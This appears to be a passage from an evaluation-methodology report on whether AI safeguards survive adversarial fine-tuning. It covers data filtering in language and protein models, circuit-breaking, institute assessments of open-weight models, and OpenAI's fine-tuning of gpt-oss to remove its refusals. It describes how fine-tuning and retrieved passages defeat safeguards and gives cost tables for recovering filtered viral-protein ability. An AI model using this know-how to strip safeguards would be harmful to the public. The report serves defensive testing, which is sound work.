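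That claim is too strong, because an attacker can supply the missing basis. Maiwald and colleagues take the same 10,000 steps as roughly enough to recover the lost performance, and estimate the cost at under $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not much training, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be the bigger obstacle. The research dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make, and really dangerous material might be harder to assemble. A report that counts only computing costs can therefore make an attack look much cheaper than it would be.

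O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, as a customer with no bad intentions might. The filtered models still lacked the filtered-out knowledge, but circuit-breaking, the safeguard that diverts a model's internal activity, quickly stopped working. Customers of a fine-tuning service could therefore weaken that kind of safeguard without trying to.

Filtered models could still answer questions using a relevant passage when the researchers put one in the prompt. Circuit-breaking largely prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a relevant passage. Testers who try each attack separately could miss such a failure.

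Scores can also be misleading, since always picking the longest answer got 46% right on the original multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a format in which the model judged each answer separately. Even so, training on deliberately false biology texts often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it taught them tricks for answering the test. A test of durability needs at least two question formats, or testers may mistake such tricks for recovered knowledge.

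### Filtering protein models

In October 2026 the UK's AISI described filtering in protein models as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". These models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as a language model learns from text, and developers usually publish the weights.

Maiwald and colleagues, most of them at the institute, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. In the strictest version, they excluded all proteins from viruses and their close relatives from the training data. They then tested the models on tasks such as filling in hidden amino acids and predicting the effects of mutations.

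The filtering mainly reduced performance on viral proteins, and the reduction was greater in larger models. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, they became much better at predicting mutations in viral proteins. Models trained without proteins labelled as viral improved only 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance. This table shows how much computing was needed to recover the ability to fill in hidden amino acids. An exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations, and the costs are based on a price of $4 an hour for an H100, a common AI chip.

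| Weights in the model | Computing to recover | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

The attack barely harmed the models' other abilities. In the models with 650 million weights, the training closed a loss gap of 0.36 to 0.44 on viral proteins and raised the loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.026.

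Harmless data also helped the attacker somewhat. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, they closed 63% of the gap between its ability to predict viral mutations and that of the unfiltered model before fine-tuning. Encyclopedia text had not helped in "Deep Ignorance", probably because it was too far from the subject. Testers should therefore try harmless data from a neighbouring field as well as unrelated data, especially if customers will be able to upload it.

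The cost estimates exclude the work of finding the proteins, which is reasonable because most of the relevant data is public. The estimates could be too high, since the researchers tried only one method of attack and cheaper ones may exist. They also trained each model only once, so the differences between model sizes are less certain than the table suggests. The tests measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

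### The open-weight models that the US institute assessed

The US institute, CAISI, has been able to fine-tune open-weight models because it can download them. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it ran the Chinese company's published weights on its own cloud servers, but tested only versions with the built-in safeguards active.

CAISI acknowledged that people can remove refusals from open-weight models, and called its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. Testing the model without removing its refusals probably made little difference in one test, where it had to develop working attacks on software, because it never refused. It matters more for openly malicious questions about hacking, most of which the model refused. Those refusals are weak evidence of what a user could get from it after a short training run.

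The two institutes assessed another Chinese model, Kimi K3, together in July 2026, after its launch but before the planned release of its weights. Their assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) covers exploit development and a simulated attack on a company network, and reports no fine-tuning. Because of how the model was hosted, they could run only a selection of tests. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so there were few refusals for fine-tuning to remove, but fine-tuning might still have improved its skills. A fine-tuning test is most useful while the developer can still withhold the weights.

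### When the developer does the training

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 117 billion weights, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed a skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend at least a million dollars on computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. That budget is far larger than the one in either of the filtering studies.

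The company first trained the model by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, until the model hardly ever refused. The company then made one version as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser, and another as capable as possible in hacking, with a command line and a set of security challenges.

The biology version improved considerably, partly because it had stopped refusing. On long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused them all, while the fine-tuned model scored higher than the human experts. Anyone testing only the released model would have badly underestimated that risk. Still, the fine-tuned model scored below OpenAI's o3 on three of the company's four biology tests, and it was worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

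Training the model for hacking did little to improve its performance. It had not been refusing those tasks, and mostly failed because it managed time poorly, had trouble with tools and gave up too early. OpenAI concluded that neither version reached the level it calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

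Wallace and colleagues listed several reasons their test may have missed the worst case. Their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they didn't restore the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. They also compared the fine-tuned model with rival open models that they hadn't fine-tuned, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

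### What outside reviewers saw

OpenAI asked the organisations METR and SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had a one-hour question session with OpenAI's researchers. The transcripts that METR (2025) describes receiving came from a fine-tuned version of another model, o4-mini, because OpenAI had tried the method on that model first.

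The review changed the test. METR noticed that o3 had beaten human experts on three of four biology tests, and asked for more training on the kind of task in the fourth, which involved finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI added training data for that kind of task and a new test. It acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations. OpenAI counts nine of METR's 17 among those, though METR's table shows eight.

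METR could not check how OpenAI decides that a model has reached the "High" level. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them, its reasons for them or how it had recorded them. Outsiders could therefore see that the fine-tuned model had scored below o3, but not how close either model was to the threshold for "High".

The review's terms were also narrow. Recommendations had to be achievable within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the weights. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI approval over METR's published account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the draft and the final paper, though it says its conclusions didn't change.

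SecureBio tested the fine-tuned biology model itself rather than only reviewing documents. It found the model generally better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, which had not received the same training, but less reliable than o3. The tests gave some independent evidence about the finished model, but couldn't show whether different training would have produced a more dangerous one.

An institute that leaves the training to a developer should ask for at least what SecureBio had. It should also ask for transcripts from the model under test and the thresholds in writing before the first results come in. Otherwise it can suggest improvements to the method but can't tell whether the developer's conclusion follows from the scores.

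### What carries over to an unreleased closed model

The general method works for any model, but the right attacker differs:

| Who might train the model | Version to start from | Controls to leave on during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, after the developer publishes the weights | The exact version it plans to publish | None |
| A customer of a fine-tuning service | The version the service offers | Screening of training data, output filters and account bans |
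| Someone who steals the weights | The release version, and any helpful-only version stored with it | None |

The case of an attacker who fine-tunes the model as a customer differs most from the open-weight studies, because the attacker has to get past the developer's controls. Testers need to find out whether disguised data gets through the screening and whether the fine-tuned model then gives harmful answers. Fine-tuning with the screening switched off shows how well the model's own safeguards hold up, but not how well the service is protected, so ideally testers would fine-tune both with and without it.

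Theft of a model's weights resembles the open-weight case, except that the attacker has to get the weights first. An attacker who also steals a helpful-only version doesn't need to undo the refusals. A developer who keeps a helpful-only version should count its security as part of the safeguard.

Data filtering could help closed models too. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that cut accuracy on a test of harmful abilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing. The developer of a closed model can also give trusted users the filtered-out information through a separate database and withhold it from everyone else, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. That wouldn't work with published weights, because any user could attach their own database.

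The dollar figures for the protein models don't carry over to frontier language models. Going from 650 million to 3 billion weights made recovery in the protein models three to six times as expensive, roughly in line with the increase in size. If that trend continued, restoring a model 300 times larger would cost about $14,000 to $24,000 in computing. This is only a rough guess, since a frontier language model has a different design, and its knowledge of a dangerous subject may be harder to isolate and restore. But it suggests testers shouldn't assume size alone will protect a filtered model from a well-funded thief.

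When testers have only a few weeks before release, they should first ask whether customers will be able to fine-tune the model. If so, they should test the fine-tuning service with both harmful and harmless data. If not, testing what a thief could do by fine-tuning a stolen copy is less urgent. The developer could run that test later on its own servers, with the institute choosing the budget and questioning the fine-tuned model.
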